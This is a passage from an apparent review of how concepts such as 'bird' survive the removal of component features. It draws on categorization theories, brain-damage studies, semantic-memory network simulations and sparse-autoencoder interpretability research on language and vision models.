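Both operations impair the classification of penguins more than that of robins, as on the prototype account. When the classifier ignores feathers and beaks, it cannot tell a penguin from a dog, because neither flies or sings. When it ignores all four properties, every similarity is 1, and any animal has a 3 in 5 chance of being classified as a bird, only because three of the five memories are of birds.

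The effect also depends on whether the edit changes the remembered animals. If feathers and beaks were removed from them too, all the animals would match on those two properties, and the robin's probability would return to 0.89. Ablation does not change the weights a network learned from birds with feathers, so it should resemble the case where the probability was 0.25. If the researcher then retrained the later layers with the ablation still in place, the result should move towards 0.89, even if the network did not recover the ablated feature. A network does not literally store a list of animals, so the numbers indicate only the direction of the effect.

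Features can also be partly removed. Medin and Schaffer represent forgetting and inattention by raising the value of a mismatch towards 1, and at 1 the property is ignored altogether. If the values for feathers and beak rise from 0.2 to 0.6, the robin's probability falls only from 0.995 to 0.96. In their own example, Medin and Schaffer raise every value from 0.1 to 0.4, and the predicted accuracy on a studied pattern falls from 91% to 63%.

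Removing a shared property may harm another concept more than the target concept. If the classifier ignores only flying, the robin's probability of being a bird falls only from 0.995 to 0.993. But flying was the only property that distinguished the bat from the dog, so the probability that a new bat brings to mind the remembered bat, rather than one of the other four animals, falls from 0.82 to 0.49.

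People seem to combine features differently for different categories. Hampton, Storms and colleagues found that features combined additively when people classified artifacts but interacted when they classified plants and creatures. If networks are similar, the losses from removing properties of "chair" might add up, whereas the effect of removing feathers from "bird" would depend on which other properties remained. The number of missing properties is also a poor predictor of how people categorize an item. When Lancaster, Shelhamer and Homa (2012) asked people to choose a category for items with one, two or three features missing, their choices depended on how closely the features correlated with one another and with the category.

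### Theories allow missing features to be rebuilt

On the theory account, birds have a hidden cause, such as bird ancestry, that produces their visible properties. Suppose an animal has a 50% chance of having this cause, and four independent effects each occur in 80% of birds and 20% of other animals. Observing one effect multiplies the odds that the animal is a bird by 0.8/0.2 = 4.

- All four observed: odds 4⁴ = 256 to 1, a probability of 256/257, or 0.996
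- Two observed, two unknown: odds 4² = 16 to 1, a probability of 16/17, or 0.94
- Two observed, two absent: odds 4² × (0.2/0.8)² = 1 to 1, a probability of 0.5

In this example, not observing half the features barely changes the probability, but observing that they are absent cancels out the evidence from the other half. An absence matters less if something explains it. If someone has plucked the animal, bare skin is equally likely whatever kind of animal it is, so only one factor of 1/4 remains. If the second absence can also be explained this way, the probability returns to 0.94.

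The hidden cause also makes it possible to infer the missing properties. With two effects observed and a third unknown, the probability of the third is

(16/17) × 0.8 + (1/17) × 0.2 = 0.76

A model that had lost the direct link from robins to feathers could still infer that a robin has feathers by first inferring that it is a bird, as long as the model kept the link from birds to feathers.

In *Inferring Unobserved Category Features With Causal Knowledge*, Rehder and Burnett (2002) tested whether people make inferences like this. They taught 54 people about invented categories, such as a species of shrimp, with four properties that each occurred in 75% of members. One group read that the first property caused the other three. A second group read nothing about causes but saw 48 examples in which the first property was strongly correlated with the others. A third group received neither the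 causal information nor the examples. Everyone then rated, from 0 to 100, how likely a new member was to have a property they could not see.

The first group gave an average rating of 71 when the only visible property was the cause and 25 when it was one of the effects. The second group's averages were 53 and 42, a difference not reliably greater than the third group's. The correlations affected the second group's judgements of how well an animal fitted the category, so the group had learned them, but most members did not use them to predict the missing property. Other researchers have found that people do use such correlations after learning a category by sorting examples and getting feedback, so the way participants learned in this study may explain the result.

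People did not rely only on causal knowledge to fill gaps. In the group that had only the 75% figures, ratings rose from 37 when no other property was present to 74 when three were. People in the causal group also gave higher ratings when more effects were visible, even when they already knew whether the cause was present and the extra effects should have added no information. A prototype may therefore be enough for some rebuilding, and causal knowledge makes it more selective.

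The effect of an edit that removes the belief about the cause itself depends on whether the weights are derived from that belief or stored separately. If a person treats feathers as evidence of a bird only because bird ancestry produces feathers, losing that belief changes each factor from 4 to 1. The probability of "bird" returns to 0.5, and so does the probability of the unseen feather. If the person has stored the weights separately, the probability of "bird" stays at 0.94 in ordinary cases. The damage would appear only in unusual cases where the usual signs mislead, such as a plucked robin or one of Keil's transformed animals.

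Removing one of two causally linked features may also be worse than removing both. In *A Context-Dependent Bayesian Account for Causal-Based Categorization*, Marchant, Quillien and Chaigneau (2023) described an invented disorder in which a gene mutation causes language difficulties, or an invented rock with a similar causal link. People rated from 1 to 7 how well different cases belonged to the category. Cases with both features averaged 5.4, cases with only the cause 2.1, cases with only the effect 2.9 and cases with neither 3.1. A prototype with positive weights predicts that cases with neither feature should be rated lowest. Only twelve people gave these ratings, so the difference between 2.9 and 3.1 means little, but cases with neither feature were clearly not rated lowest.

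Twelve other people rated how strongly they would expect each case if the causal story were true, and gave the case with neither property a 4.8. Marchant and colleagues explain the gap between 4.8 and 3.1 by saying that people judge membership with Bayes' rule. A patient with neither the mutation nor language difficulties fits the story, but so does someone without the disorder.

### When nothing useful remains

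A single condition settles whether the retained features could still support the concept. Let C be whether the concept applies and R the retained features taken together. The features are useless for recognising the concept if their mutual information with it is zero:

I(C; R) = Σ P(c, r) log₂ [P(c, r) / (P(c) P(r))] = 0

Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero exactly when P(c | r) = P(c) for every possible combination r of retained features, so that knowing them never changes the probability of "bird". Among the five remembered animals, this holds only when the classifier ignores all four properties.

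*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) examines how much other information can survive when a concept is erased so completely that no classifier, linear or nonlinear, can recover it. Its method guarantees perfect erasure only if the representations take a finite set of values and the researcher knows their distribution, which is hard to estimate from a small sample.

Removing the features that individually best predict the concept may not meet the condition, partly because many weak features can add up. Suppose ten features each independently multiply the odds of "bird" by 1.5, starting from even odds. Any one of them raises the probability only from 50% to 60%, so it may not seem worth removing, but together they raise it to 98%.

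Another problem is duplication. *Importance measures derived from random forests* uses the chain rule for mutual information, which for two features is

I(F₁, F₂; C) = I(F₁; C) + I(F₂; C | F₁)

If F₁ and F₂ are perfect copies and each carries 1 bit about the concept, the second term is zero, because F₂ adds nothing once F₁ is known. The pair carries 1 bit in total, and removing either copy leaves that bit intact. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) describes the same situation for two neurons. Each has a high importance score, yet either can replace the other if the outgoing weights are adjusted.

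Ranking features by how much performance drops when each is removed makes duplication harder to see. If two features carry the same information, removing either one leaves the other in place, so both score zero and a researcher might leave both in. *Assessing high-order effects in feature importance via predictability decomposition* (2024) proposes dividing this kind of score into a part unique to the feature, a part it shares with other features, and a part that exists only in combination with them.

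Removing a concept is also harder when the information about it exists only in a combination of features. Suppose each sock in a pair is independently black or white with equal probability. Neither sock's colour alone gives any information about whether the pair matches, but the two colours together determine it. In the chain rule, the first term is now 0 and the second is 1 bit. A researcher who removed every feature that predicted "matching" on its own would remove neither sock's colour. *A Rigorous Information-Theoretic Definition of Redundancy and Relevancy in Feature Selection* (2021) reports that two methods that add features one at a time failed to select the relevant ones in a simulated dataset where nearly all the information was in combinations. Once someone has found the combination, such a concept is easy to remove, because deleting either half is enough.

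Switching features off in pairs can help to distinguish these cases. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) concerns a network trained on gene activity in single cells. It cites an earlier study of 20 pairs of related features, in which switching off both features always had less effect than the sum of their separate effects, and it calls this redundancy. Redundancy can also mean backup copies, but those would produce the opposite pattern, with little effect from removing either one and a large effect from removing both. Overlapping effects are more consistent with two features that are steps in the same process, where switching off either one has most of the effect of switching off both.

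### Testable predictions

The prototype, exemplar and theory accounts share more of these predictions than their differences might suggest. The definitional account contradicts the first two predictions because it treats all members alike and allows no substitute for a missing condition.

| Prediction | Reason | Test in a model | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical members survive longest | They are further above the threshold and closer to more remembered members | Ablate more and more features of "bird" and compare robins with penguins | Robins fail as soon as penguins |
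| Redundancy protects the concept | The remaining features still carry information about it | Ablate overlapping features one at a time, then together | One ablation does as much damage as removing the whole group |
| Removing shared features damages neighbours | A property such as flying also helps to identify other things | Ablate "flies" and test bats as well as birds | Damage to other concepts does not depend on which features they share |
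| Causal knowledge permits rebuilding | A known cause predicts its missing effects | Ablate "has feathers", then ask about an animal's covering with and without mentioning its ancestry | Mentioning the cause does not help the property return |
| Marking a feature absent does more damage than ignoring it | A false absence counts as evidence against the concept | Compare zero ablation before and after the later layers adapt to it | Adapting the later layers makes no difference |

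## What happens to human concepts when knowledge of features is damaged?

Brain damage sometimes destroys one kind of knowledge and spares another. Patients with such damage are the closest human counterpart to an ablated network, although disease determines the site and size of the lesion, and researchers cannot remove a single feature such as "has feathers" from a person's knowledge.

### Patients who lose living things

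*Category Specific Semantic Impairments* (Warrington and Shallice, 1984) reports on four people recovering from herpes simplex encephalitis, a viral infection that damages the brain's temporal lobes. Two of them spoke fluently enough to name or describe 96 pictures, half of animals and plants and half of inanimate objects. J.B.R. identified 90% of the objects and 6% of the living things. S.B.Y. identified 75% of the objects and none of the living things. Both did about as badly with living things when they heard the words instead. S.B.Y. could explain that an umbrella protects people from water, but defined a wasp as a "bird that flies". Both kept some general knowledge of living things. When they heard the names, J.B.R. gave the right broad category for 90% of them and S.B.Y. for 75%.

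The losses did not exactly match the division between living and nonliving things. J.B.R. tried to define twelve words from each of 26 categories, and defined ten items of clothing, ten vehicles and no flowers, fruit, trees or vegetables. But he also defined ten body parts, and only two musical instruments and one precious stone. Warrington and Shallice therefore suggested that the damage affected knowledge of how things look, feel and taste. People tell a lion from a tiger by its coat, but a jar from a vase by its use. This explains his difficulty with precious stones, which differ mainly in appearance, but Warrington and Shallice acknowledge that it does not explain the results for body parts or musical instruments.

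Other patients have more trouble with objects than with living things, so living things are not simply harder. After a stroke, one woman matched 86% of animal names to the right picture but only 63% of object names.

A more serious difficulty for the sensory explanation is that many of these patients have also lost knowledge that isn't about appearance. Someone who has only forgotten what a cow looks like should still know that it gives milk. One patient identified only 58% of animals from spoken descriptions that left out appearance, such as "king of the jungle", although healthy people had rated the descriptions easy.

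### Damaging feature units in a small network

In *A Computational Model of Semantic Memory Impairment*, Farah and McClelland (1991) showed that losing visual knowledge alone could produce both effects. They first asked 42 students to underline words in dictionary definitions. Half the students marked words about appearance, and the other half marked words about use. Definitions of living things contained 7.7 visual descriptions for each functional one, compared with 1.4 for nonliving things.

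Their network had 24 units for names, 24 for pictures and 80 for meaning. Of the meaning units, 60 carried visual information and 20 carried functional information. Name and picture units were connected only through the meaning units, which were also connected to one another. The network represented each of ten living and ten nonliving things as a random pattern over these units. Living things used an average of 16.1 visual and 2.1 functional units, while nonliving things used 9.4 visual and 6.7 functional units. Training adjusted the weights until each name produced the right picture and each picture the right name.

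Farah and McClelland then destroyed units in one pool at random, with each unit having a 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 99% chance of being destroyed. They repeated each lesion five times on a fresh copy of the network, and counted an answer as correct if it was closer to the right pattern than to any of the other 19. They also measured how well activity in the functional units matched the correct pattern, on a scale where the intact network scores 1.

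| Units destroyed | Living things matched | Nonliving things matched | Functional pattern, living | Functional pattern, nonliving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of visual | 86% | 91% | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| 80% of visual | 22% | 80% | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| 99% of visual | 5% | 73% | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| 99% of functional | 100% | 73% | not measured separately | not measured separately |

Without visual units, an average living thing loses 88% of its pattern and an average nonliving thing loses 58%, which accounts for the difference in matching. The last two columns are more surprising because the visual lesions left every functional unit intact. Each unit depends partly on signals from the other units in its pattern, and when most of those are gone, the remaining units cannot reach their proper values. Farah and McClelland call this a need for "critical mass". Similarly, an ablation could make a model worse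 at facts about birds that the researcher never touched, because those facts, though still stored, would have too little support to appear.

How much damage a concept can withstand also depends on training. The main network used weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little after each round and so spreads knowledge over many connections. The same lesions impaired a version trained without weight decay much more.

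Farah and McClelland built the unequal shares of visual and functional units into the network, so the simulation shows that such a system could produce the patients' symptoms, but not that the brain works this way. It also can't test whether typical members of a category survive longest, because the patterns were random and no living thing was more typical than another.

### Semantic dementia

Semantic dementia gives better evidence about typical members. In this disease the front parts of both temporal lobes slowly waste away, and patients lose their knowledge of almost every kind of thing, whether they see it, hear it or read its name. Their speech stays fluent and their memory for recent events is fairly good. One man could still give his wife directions on a drive through the country, but he pointed at some sheep and asked her what they were.

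*The neural and computational bases of semantic cognition* (Lambon Ralph, Jefferies and colleagues, 2017) reports that three things predict whether a patient will succeed with an item: how familiar it is, how typical it is of its category, and how specific the required knowledge is. So patients tend to lose "poodle" before "dog" and "dog" before "animal", and to lose an atypical bird before a typical one that is equally familiar.

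*Structure and Deterioration of Semantic Memory* (Rogers, Lambon Ralph and colleagues, 2004) followed 15 patients over 57 naming sessions. As their disease progressed, patients more often gave no name or one that was correct but too broad. Wrong names from the same domain, such as "horse" for a zebra, became more common and then less common. Patients hardly ever gave an animal the name of an object.

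Three patients also drew animals and objects, either when given only the name or after seeing a picture and then counting to 15. They left out distinctive features but almost never those that most animals share, and they added common features where these did not belong, such as four legs on a swan. They made few errors when they could see the picture as they drew, so they had not simply lost the ability to draw.

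In semantic dementia, knowledge of typical members lasts longest, but atypical members don't drop out of the category as the prototype calculation for a penguin without feathers suggested they would. Patients forget the properties that distinguish a penguin and treat it as an ordinary bird, and later as an ordinary animal. The results probably differ because semantic dementia affects distinctive properties first, whereas ablating "has feathers" removes a property that all birds share. Semantic dementia is therefore a poor guide to the effects of that ablation.

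### A hub and its spokes

Rogers and colleagues reproduced these errors in a network with a different design. One layer held visual features and another held names and statements such as "can fly". Both connected to a middle layer in which no unit stood for any particular feature. The network learned about 48 objects in six categories by producing descriptions from appearances, appearances from names, and so on. Through this training, it developed similar middle-layer patterns for objects that looked alike and had similar descriptions.

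Rogers and colleagues imitated the disease by removing a growing share of the network's connections. The damaged network could still produce "has eyes" from almost any animal-like pattern, but it could produce "has stripes" only from a pattern very close to the one for zebras. Once damage had shifted the zebra's pattern, the network no longer produced "has stripes", and the nearest stable pattern was often that of another animal, such as a horse.

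Patients usually find broad categories easier than narrow ones, but the network also predicted an exception for fruit. Fruits look more like small manufactured objects than like animals, so a damaged network tends to classify them as man-made. The most impaired patients made the same error. They sorted pictures of fruit into "living" and "man-made" no better than chance, yet made no mistakes when choosing between land animals, air creatures, and fruit and vegetables. The result was less clear with written words, partly because few severely impaired patients took that test.

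Rogers and colleagues' network is an early version of the hub-and-spoke account. The spokes are brain areas that each handle one kind of information, such as sight, sound or hand movements. The hub, at the front of the temporal lobes, connects the spokes and represents which things are alike overall. Damage to the hub should therefore affect all categories, while damage to a spoke should mainly affect the categories that depend on it.

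Researchers have tested this in healthy volunteers with magnetic pulses that briefly disrupt a chosen area of the brain. Lambon Ralph and colleagues report that pulses to the side of the hub slowed naming in general, while pulses to an area that handles hand actions slowed the naming of man-made objects. *Category-Specific versus Category-General Semantic Impairment Induced by Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation* points out that both effects occurred within the same brain, so differences between patients or long-term compensation cannot explain them. This is the closest human equivalent of a run-time ablation, but slower naming is a much milder effect than the loss of a concept.

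The hub spans both temporal lobes, and damage to one usually does far less harm than damage to both. A simulation with a two-sided hub gave the same result even when the total damage was equal. In people, the undamaged side can also take on more of the work.

These two networks correspond roughly to the two views on whether features are parts of a concept. In Farah and McClelland's network, the meaning of "bird" is only a pattern of visual and functional units, so removing features removes part of the concept. In Rogers and colleagues' network, the pattern for "bird" is separate from the units for feathers and flight, though it depends on them to form and to stay stable. Each network reproduces the impairments of the patients it was built to explain, so those impairments alone don't show which view is right.

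### Shared features or separate stores?

Lorraine Tyler and Helen Moss's conceptual-structure account explains category-specific deficits by which features occur together, rather than by separate visual and functional stores. Animals share many features, such as eyes and legs, that support one another, but a tiger's stripes are only weakly linked to other features. A tool's distinctive features are usually linked to its use, as a saw's teeth are to cutting. Damage should therefore remove knowledge of a tiger's stripes early, leaving a patient who knows that a tiger is an animal but can't tell it from a lion.

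In the feature lists that Rogers and colleagues used, which contain 618 properties of 62 things, animals have nearly as many shared properties as distinctive ones, while man-made objects have mostly distinctive ones. Devlin, Gonnerman and Andersen produced category-specific deficits in a network that grouped features by type but not by category. The deficits depended mainly on how features correlated within each category.

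Alfonso Caramazza and Jennifer Shelton argued in 1998 that the categories themselves are separate. *Neuropsychological evidence for the temporal dynamics of category-specific naming* summarises their view as the claim that evolution produced specialised mechanisms for natural and man-made things. Damage to one mechanism should then remove every kind of knowledge about its category. One of Farah's own patients fits this well, since she scored at chance on both visual and nonvisual questions about living things but far above chance on nonvisual questions about objects. Farah and McClelland's network predicts a milder loss of nonvisual knowledge about living things.

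Some brain imaging also supports the view that the brain handles different categories separately. One region of "visual" cortex responds more to man-made things than to animals even in people blind from birth, so visual experience can't be the cause. Lambon Ralph and colleagues reply that this region connects directly to the areas for hand actions, which blind people use as much as sighted people do.

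The encephalitis patients provide evidence against a separate store for living things. They are worse at telling dogs from other animals than knives from other tools, but equally bad at distinguishing breeds of dog and types of knife. Lambon Ralph and colleagues infer that the infection damages an area needed to separate easily confused things, and that animals are usually more alike than tools. They say this needs more testing. If they are right, the patients did not lose the category itself, and J.B.R.'s trouble with precious stones is less of an anomaly.

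### Lost or out of reach?

Failing a naming test is weak evidence that someone has lost a concept. S.B.Y. named none of the object pictures but identified 75% of them by describing them. A tester could also wrongly conclude that a concept remains, because people with semantic dementia can often repeat a word they no longer understand. In *Breakdown of category-specific word representations in a brain-constrained neurocomputational model*, simulated damage likewise impaired comprehension more than repetition.

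Comprehension tests are also problematic because their results depend on the alternatives offered. Rogers and colleagues asked two severely impaired patients to match a word such as "duck" to one of two pictures. The patients did worst when the other picture was a close relative, such as a penguin, and best when it was unrelated, such as a trumpet. Whether they seemed to have lost the concept of a duck would therefore depend on which other picture was used.

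Warrington and Shallice proposed using consistency to tell a lost concept from an inaccessible one. A patient who has lost the knowledge should fail on the same items every time, whereas unreliable access should make the failures vary. J.B.R. and S.B.Y. were fairly consistent when they saw the same pictures twice, so Warrington and Shallice concluded that the knowledge itself had deteriorated.

Farah and McClelland's network casts doubt on this test. When they cut all the connections from the name units to the visual meaning units, the network failed with every name of a living thing but still recognised every picture. Its failures were consistent because the same items always depended on the missing connections. A patient had a similar problem. When asked what a rhinoceros was, he could say only that it was an animal, but when shown a picture of one, he said it was enormous, weighed over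 a ton and lived in Africa.

Relearning makes the damage even harder to interpret. People who survive encephalitis partly recover and relearn, whereas in semantic dementia the decline outpaces any relearning. Lambon Ralph and colleagues describe simulations of both histories in the hub-and-spoke network. Gradual damage impairs all categories about equally. Sudden damage followed by retraining leaves the network better at man-made things than at animals, because it no longer has enough capacity to relearn the small differences between animals.

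## Do the features found in AI models correspond to the parts of a concept?

To test what remains of "bird" without its component features, a researcher first needs to find model features that represent those components. The obvious method is to search an SAE's dictionary for features that respond to feathers, beaks, flight and so on, and ablate them. This method depends on three conditions that often fail: the feature labelled "feathers" is active wherever the network represents feathers, no other feature also represents them, and a second SAE trained on the same layer would produce the same list of features.

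### Splitting and absorption

Researchers choose in advance how many features an SAE will have. When they choose a larger number, a broad feature often splits into narrower ones, such as "maths" into "algebra" and "geometry". Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied this with the first letters of words, where the right answer is indisputable. In an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, they found one feature for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens starting with a capital "L". Ablating only the lowercase feature would not affect the model's knowledge that "London" starts with L. Such a split is fairly easy to detect, because a probe that uses both features does clearly better than one that uses a single feature.

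Absorption is harder to notice. Another feature looked like a good detector of words starting with S, scoring 0.81 on a measure where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. But it stayed at zero on the word "short", even though the model can spell "short" and a probe could read the S from the same activation. A different feature, which responds to "short" and "SHORT", was active instead. Its direction pointed only slightly towards "starts with S", but it activated so strongly on this word that it supplied about as much of the S signal as the main feature normally does. Ablating it weakened the model's preference for S as the first letter more than ablating any other feature did. When Chanin and colleagues first removed its S component, ablating the rest had no significant effect.

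The penalty that keeps most features at zero leads training to favour a "penguin" feature that includes the feathers and a "feathers" feature that stays at zero on penguins. Suppose that "has feathers" and "penguin" are perpendicular directions of length 1, and that the activation for a penguin contains one unit of each. Two separate features need strengths of 1 and 1, a total of 2. A single feature of length 1 pointing halfway between them produces the same activation with a strength of √2, or about 1.41, so the penalty is smaller.

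If a researcher then sets the "feathers" feature to zero, the model's representation of a penguin doesn't change, because the feature was already at zero. Removing feathers would seem to affect the penguin less than the robin, which is the opposite of what the prototype account predicts, but the reason would be unrelated to typicality. Projecting out the whole feather direction avoids this particular problem.

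Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had published. Absorption was more common in SAEs with more features or a stricter limit on how many could be active at once. Their count is probably too low because it includes only cases where the main feature is completely inactive and one other feature clearly activates in its place.

### Is there one correct list?

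A larger or better SAE might still find the right features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tests this possibility. It defines canonical units as a unique and complete list of atomic items, meaning items that don't break down into smaller ones.

One test of completeness added features from a larger SAE, one at a time, to a smaller SAE for the same layer of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. If a feature helped the smaller SAE reconstruct activations, the smaller SAE had been missing some of the information in that feature. Features with no close counterpart in the smaller SAE tended to improve reconstruction. Going from 768 features to 1,536 added 657 such features, including one for the phrase "make sure". If an SAE has no feature for a property, that property can't be selected for ablation, so ablation leaves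 it in place.

To test whether features are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the feature directions of the first. It approximated each direction as a sum of about four others on average. The direction for "Einstein" broke down into directions for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The sums captured only 55% of the variation in the directions. Still, a language model given descriptions of the parts correctly picked the original feature out of five 73% of the time.

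Leask and colleagues explain composite features with an example of coloured shapes. A network that represents three colours and three shapes needs six features, two of which are active for each object. An SAE with room for nine features can instead have one for each combination, such as "blue square". Training for sparsity favours this dictionary because only one feature is active for each object. But it has no feature for "blue", so ablating "blue square" leaves blue circles and blue triangles unaffected. Ablating all three blue features would remove blue, but it would also remove the shape of every blue object.

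"German" and "scientist" are plausible parts of a concept of Einstein, but the capital E is part of his name. The feature for the Android operating system broke down into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities, and the cities are at most mentioned in the same texts as Android. So even an accurate decomposition of a direction mixes properties that make up a concept with properties that only accompany it. It also doesn't show that the network builds "Einstein" from these parts.

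Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, give the best reason so far to think that a correct list of features exists. They assume that every activation is a sum of a few atomic features, and prove that, if so, an SAE with a suitable limit on active features will recover the most common atomic features first. Larger SAEs should keep these and add rarer ones. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on two models that turn a whole text into one list of numbers. About 70% of the feature directions in the SAEs with 4,096 features had a close match in every larger SAE.

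They also found that broad features can return. The feature for words starting with "a" got worse as the SAE grew, as splitting would predict, but then improved at the largest sizes. When they let the smaller SAEs use more features at once, the dip disappeared. Splitting may therefore come mostly from too strict a limit on active features. This is a serious challenge to Leask and colleagues, but the evidence comes from models that summarise texts rather than from the layers of a model that writes them. Also, 30% of the features still had no match in at least one larger SAE.

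If Peng and colleagues are right, ablation lists should improve as SAEs grow, with rare properties appearing last. But an ablation would still be ambiguous whenever one feature implies another, as "penguin" implies "has feathers". Peng and colleagues note that the same activation then has more than one description. With a as the feather direction, b as the penguin direction, and p and q as their strengths,

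p·a + q·b = (p + λq)·a + q·(b − λa)

for any λ. Both descriptions use two features, and for any λ of zero or more these are active on the same inputs. If p and q are both 1 and λ is 0.5, ablating "feathers" removes 1 unit of the feather direction under the first description and 1.5 units under the second. The activations alone do not settle which amount is right.

### The same layer, different features

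An SAE starts training from random numbers set by a "seed". In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their seed. Two SAEs with 131,000 features each, trained on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. They concluded that an SAE is a useful way to divide up activations, not a full list of what the model "truly" uses.

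In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature had a 75% chance of a close match in another run, but most features reappeared either nearly every time or almost never. The higher average may be due to their much smaller dictionaries, because rare features were less stable. Removing unstable features did less harm to next-word prediction than removing a quarter as many stable ones, and many unstable features responded only to fragments of words.

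As a group, though, the unstable features covered nearly the same region of activation space in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues infer that different SAEs often find the same region but use different axes to describe it. If so, ablating one such feature would remove an arbitrary part of the region, and neighbouring features would still cover the rest.

For removal, it matters less whether two features point the same way than whether ablating them has the same effect. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this on two vision networks, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li trained five SAEs per setting and paired the features of any two so that the paired directions agreed as closely as possible overall. Li then ablated a feature, separately ablated its partner in the other SAE, and compared the two changes in the network's final output on the same images:

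error = Σ‖second change − first change‖² / Σ‖first change‖²

A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25, which means that the difference between the two changes is at most half the size of the first change. If the second change is in the same direction but half as large, the error is 0.25. A second change of equal size passes if its direction is within about 29 degrees of the first. If the second ablation did nothing, the error would be 1.

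| Network and layer | Features in each SAE | Average number active at once | Matched pairs that pass | Features that pass in all four other SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 552 | 12% | 8% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 223 | 41% | 33% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 76 | 70% | 58% |

In two controls, no pair passed. In one, the second SAE kept random directions and learned only when to activate them. In the other, which Li added after seeing the main results, each feature was paired with another feature's partner. In a third control, with SAEs trained on artificial noise that had the same overall statistics as the real activations, one pair passed in one setting and none in the other. Chance agreement therefore does not explain the passes. The bound of 0.25 is a choice, but the ranking of the settings is the same under other bounds. For layer 6 of DINOv2, the share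 that passes is 7.5% with a bound of 0.1 and 16% with a bound of 0.5.

Similar directions did not guarantee similar effects. In layer 6 of DINOv2, 512 pairs agreed closely in both the direction that the feature adds and the direction that sets how strongly it responds, but 208 of these pairs still failed the test. Splitting explains few of the failures. When Li replaced the partner with a weighted mixture of all the second SAE's features, passes in that layer rose only from 304 to 345 out of 2,560. This is in some tension with the idea that different seeds only produce different axes for the same region. But two sets of features can cover the same region and still be active on different images, and Gerasimov and colleagues compared directions in a language model, not effects in a vision network.

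If someone ablates "beak" in one SAE and "bird" remains, the result may depend partly on that SAE. Repeating the ablation on SAEs trained with a few other seeds would show how much. Li also tried to name the features after the objects people had outlined in the images, but more than 90% of the features matched no category well enough to get a name. The categories were whole objects, so many of the unnamed features may represent parts or textures.

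### Concepts that fill a region

All of this assumes that each property is a direction of some kind, but some concepts seem to have a different shape. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) examined Llama 3.1 8B's activations for words for days, colours, ages and temperatures placed in fixed sentences. The days of the week lay on a loop, as earlier work had found, and the colours lay on a curved surface with hue running around it. Moving an activation along such a shape, for instance from Wednesday towards Thursday, changed the model's predictions smoothly, so the shape affects what the model does.

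A loop needs at least two dimensions. Suppose the seven days are equally spaced around a circle, with Monday at the far right. Projecting out the vertical direction gives Tuesday the same position as Sunday, Wednesday the same as Saturday, and Thursday the same as Friday. Only Monday still has a unique position. The model would lose part of its ability to tell days apart, but it would not lose any single day or any recognisable property of days.

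SAEs cover these shapes with many small, overlapping features. For example, some features for calendar years activate on a particular final digit, while others indicate the decade. Bhalla and colleagues found that reconstructing a shape takes far more features than the shape has dimensions. Ablating a "Wednesday" feature would therefore leave overlapping features that still carry some of the same information. It could also push the activation off the loop, where the network's activations normally never lie, and any odd behaviour might then come from the unfamiliar activation rather than from a missing concept. The overlap would also explain some of the disagreement between seeds, because many different sets of features can cover a loop equally well.

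Bhalla and colleagues argue that networks likely compute with such shapes rather than with single directions. They acknowledge that their mathematical model, in which the shapes are added together, is an assumption. Another reason for doubt is earlier work, cited by Gerasimov and colleagues, showing that SAEs trained on networks with random weights can also yield features with sensible-looking labels. A network that has learned nothing has no concept of a bird, so a convincing label is weak evidence that a feature is a real component of the model.

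Features still matter to what a model does, since ablating the "short" feature affected spelling. But a feature can carry information that a model uses without being a separate part of the model's computation, just as a grid reference gives a town's location although the town isn't made of grid squares. Ablating a list of features therefore also tests whether those features capture the properties they are meant to represent. If the model still has the concept "bird" afterward, it may have rebuilt the concept from other properties, or the ablation may never have removed the properties on the list.

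### Do models group things as people do?

Even with a perfect list, the psychological predictions would apply only if models organise concepts roughly as people do. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) compared more than 40 language models with human ratings of 1,049 items in 34 categories, taken from the classic experiments by Rosch and by McCloskey and Glucksberg. They clustered each model's representations of the items and scored how well the clusters matched the human categories, from 0 (chance) to 1 (a perfect match). The average was about 0.45 for the input layer and 0.55 for each model's best layer. Model size made little difference. BERT-large, a 2018 model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, as good as or better than models a hundred times larger.

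This agreement doesn't favour any one account, because prototype, exemplar and theory accounts all predict that robins will be grouped with sparrows and chairs with tables. Typicality is more informative. Shani and colleagues compared people's typicality ratings with how close each item's representation was to that of its category name, such as "robin" to "bird". The rank correlation was 0.38 for BERT and below 0.15 for most models of the kind now used in chatbots. It was even lower in the layers that separated categories best.

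This is weak evidence against a prototype organisation, because closeness to the word "bird" is a crude measure of typicality. A fairer test would count the model features that an item shares with other members of its category, as Rosch and Mervis did with attributes. Shani and colleagues also conclude that models compress categories more efficiently than people do but lose nuance. However, their score depends partly on how close together a cluster's members lie in the model's own representation, and their clustering method selects for that closeness, so human categories were likely to score worse.

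Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*, came closer to counting shared features, though they used single neurons rather than SAE features. For each concept, they collected the neurons whose activity best separated 400 sentences about it from 1,000 sentences about other things. They then measured the overlap between the sets for two concepts. In the largest model they tested, with 12 billion parameters, this overlap correlated at 0.79 with people's ratings of how similar the concepts are. The agreement between people was 0.84. Comparing the models' representations of the single words gave a correlation of at most 0.25, which suggests that Shani and colleagues' low figures are partly due to their measure.

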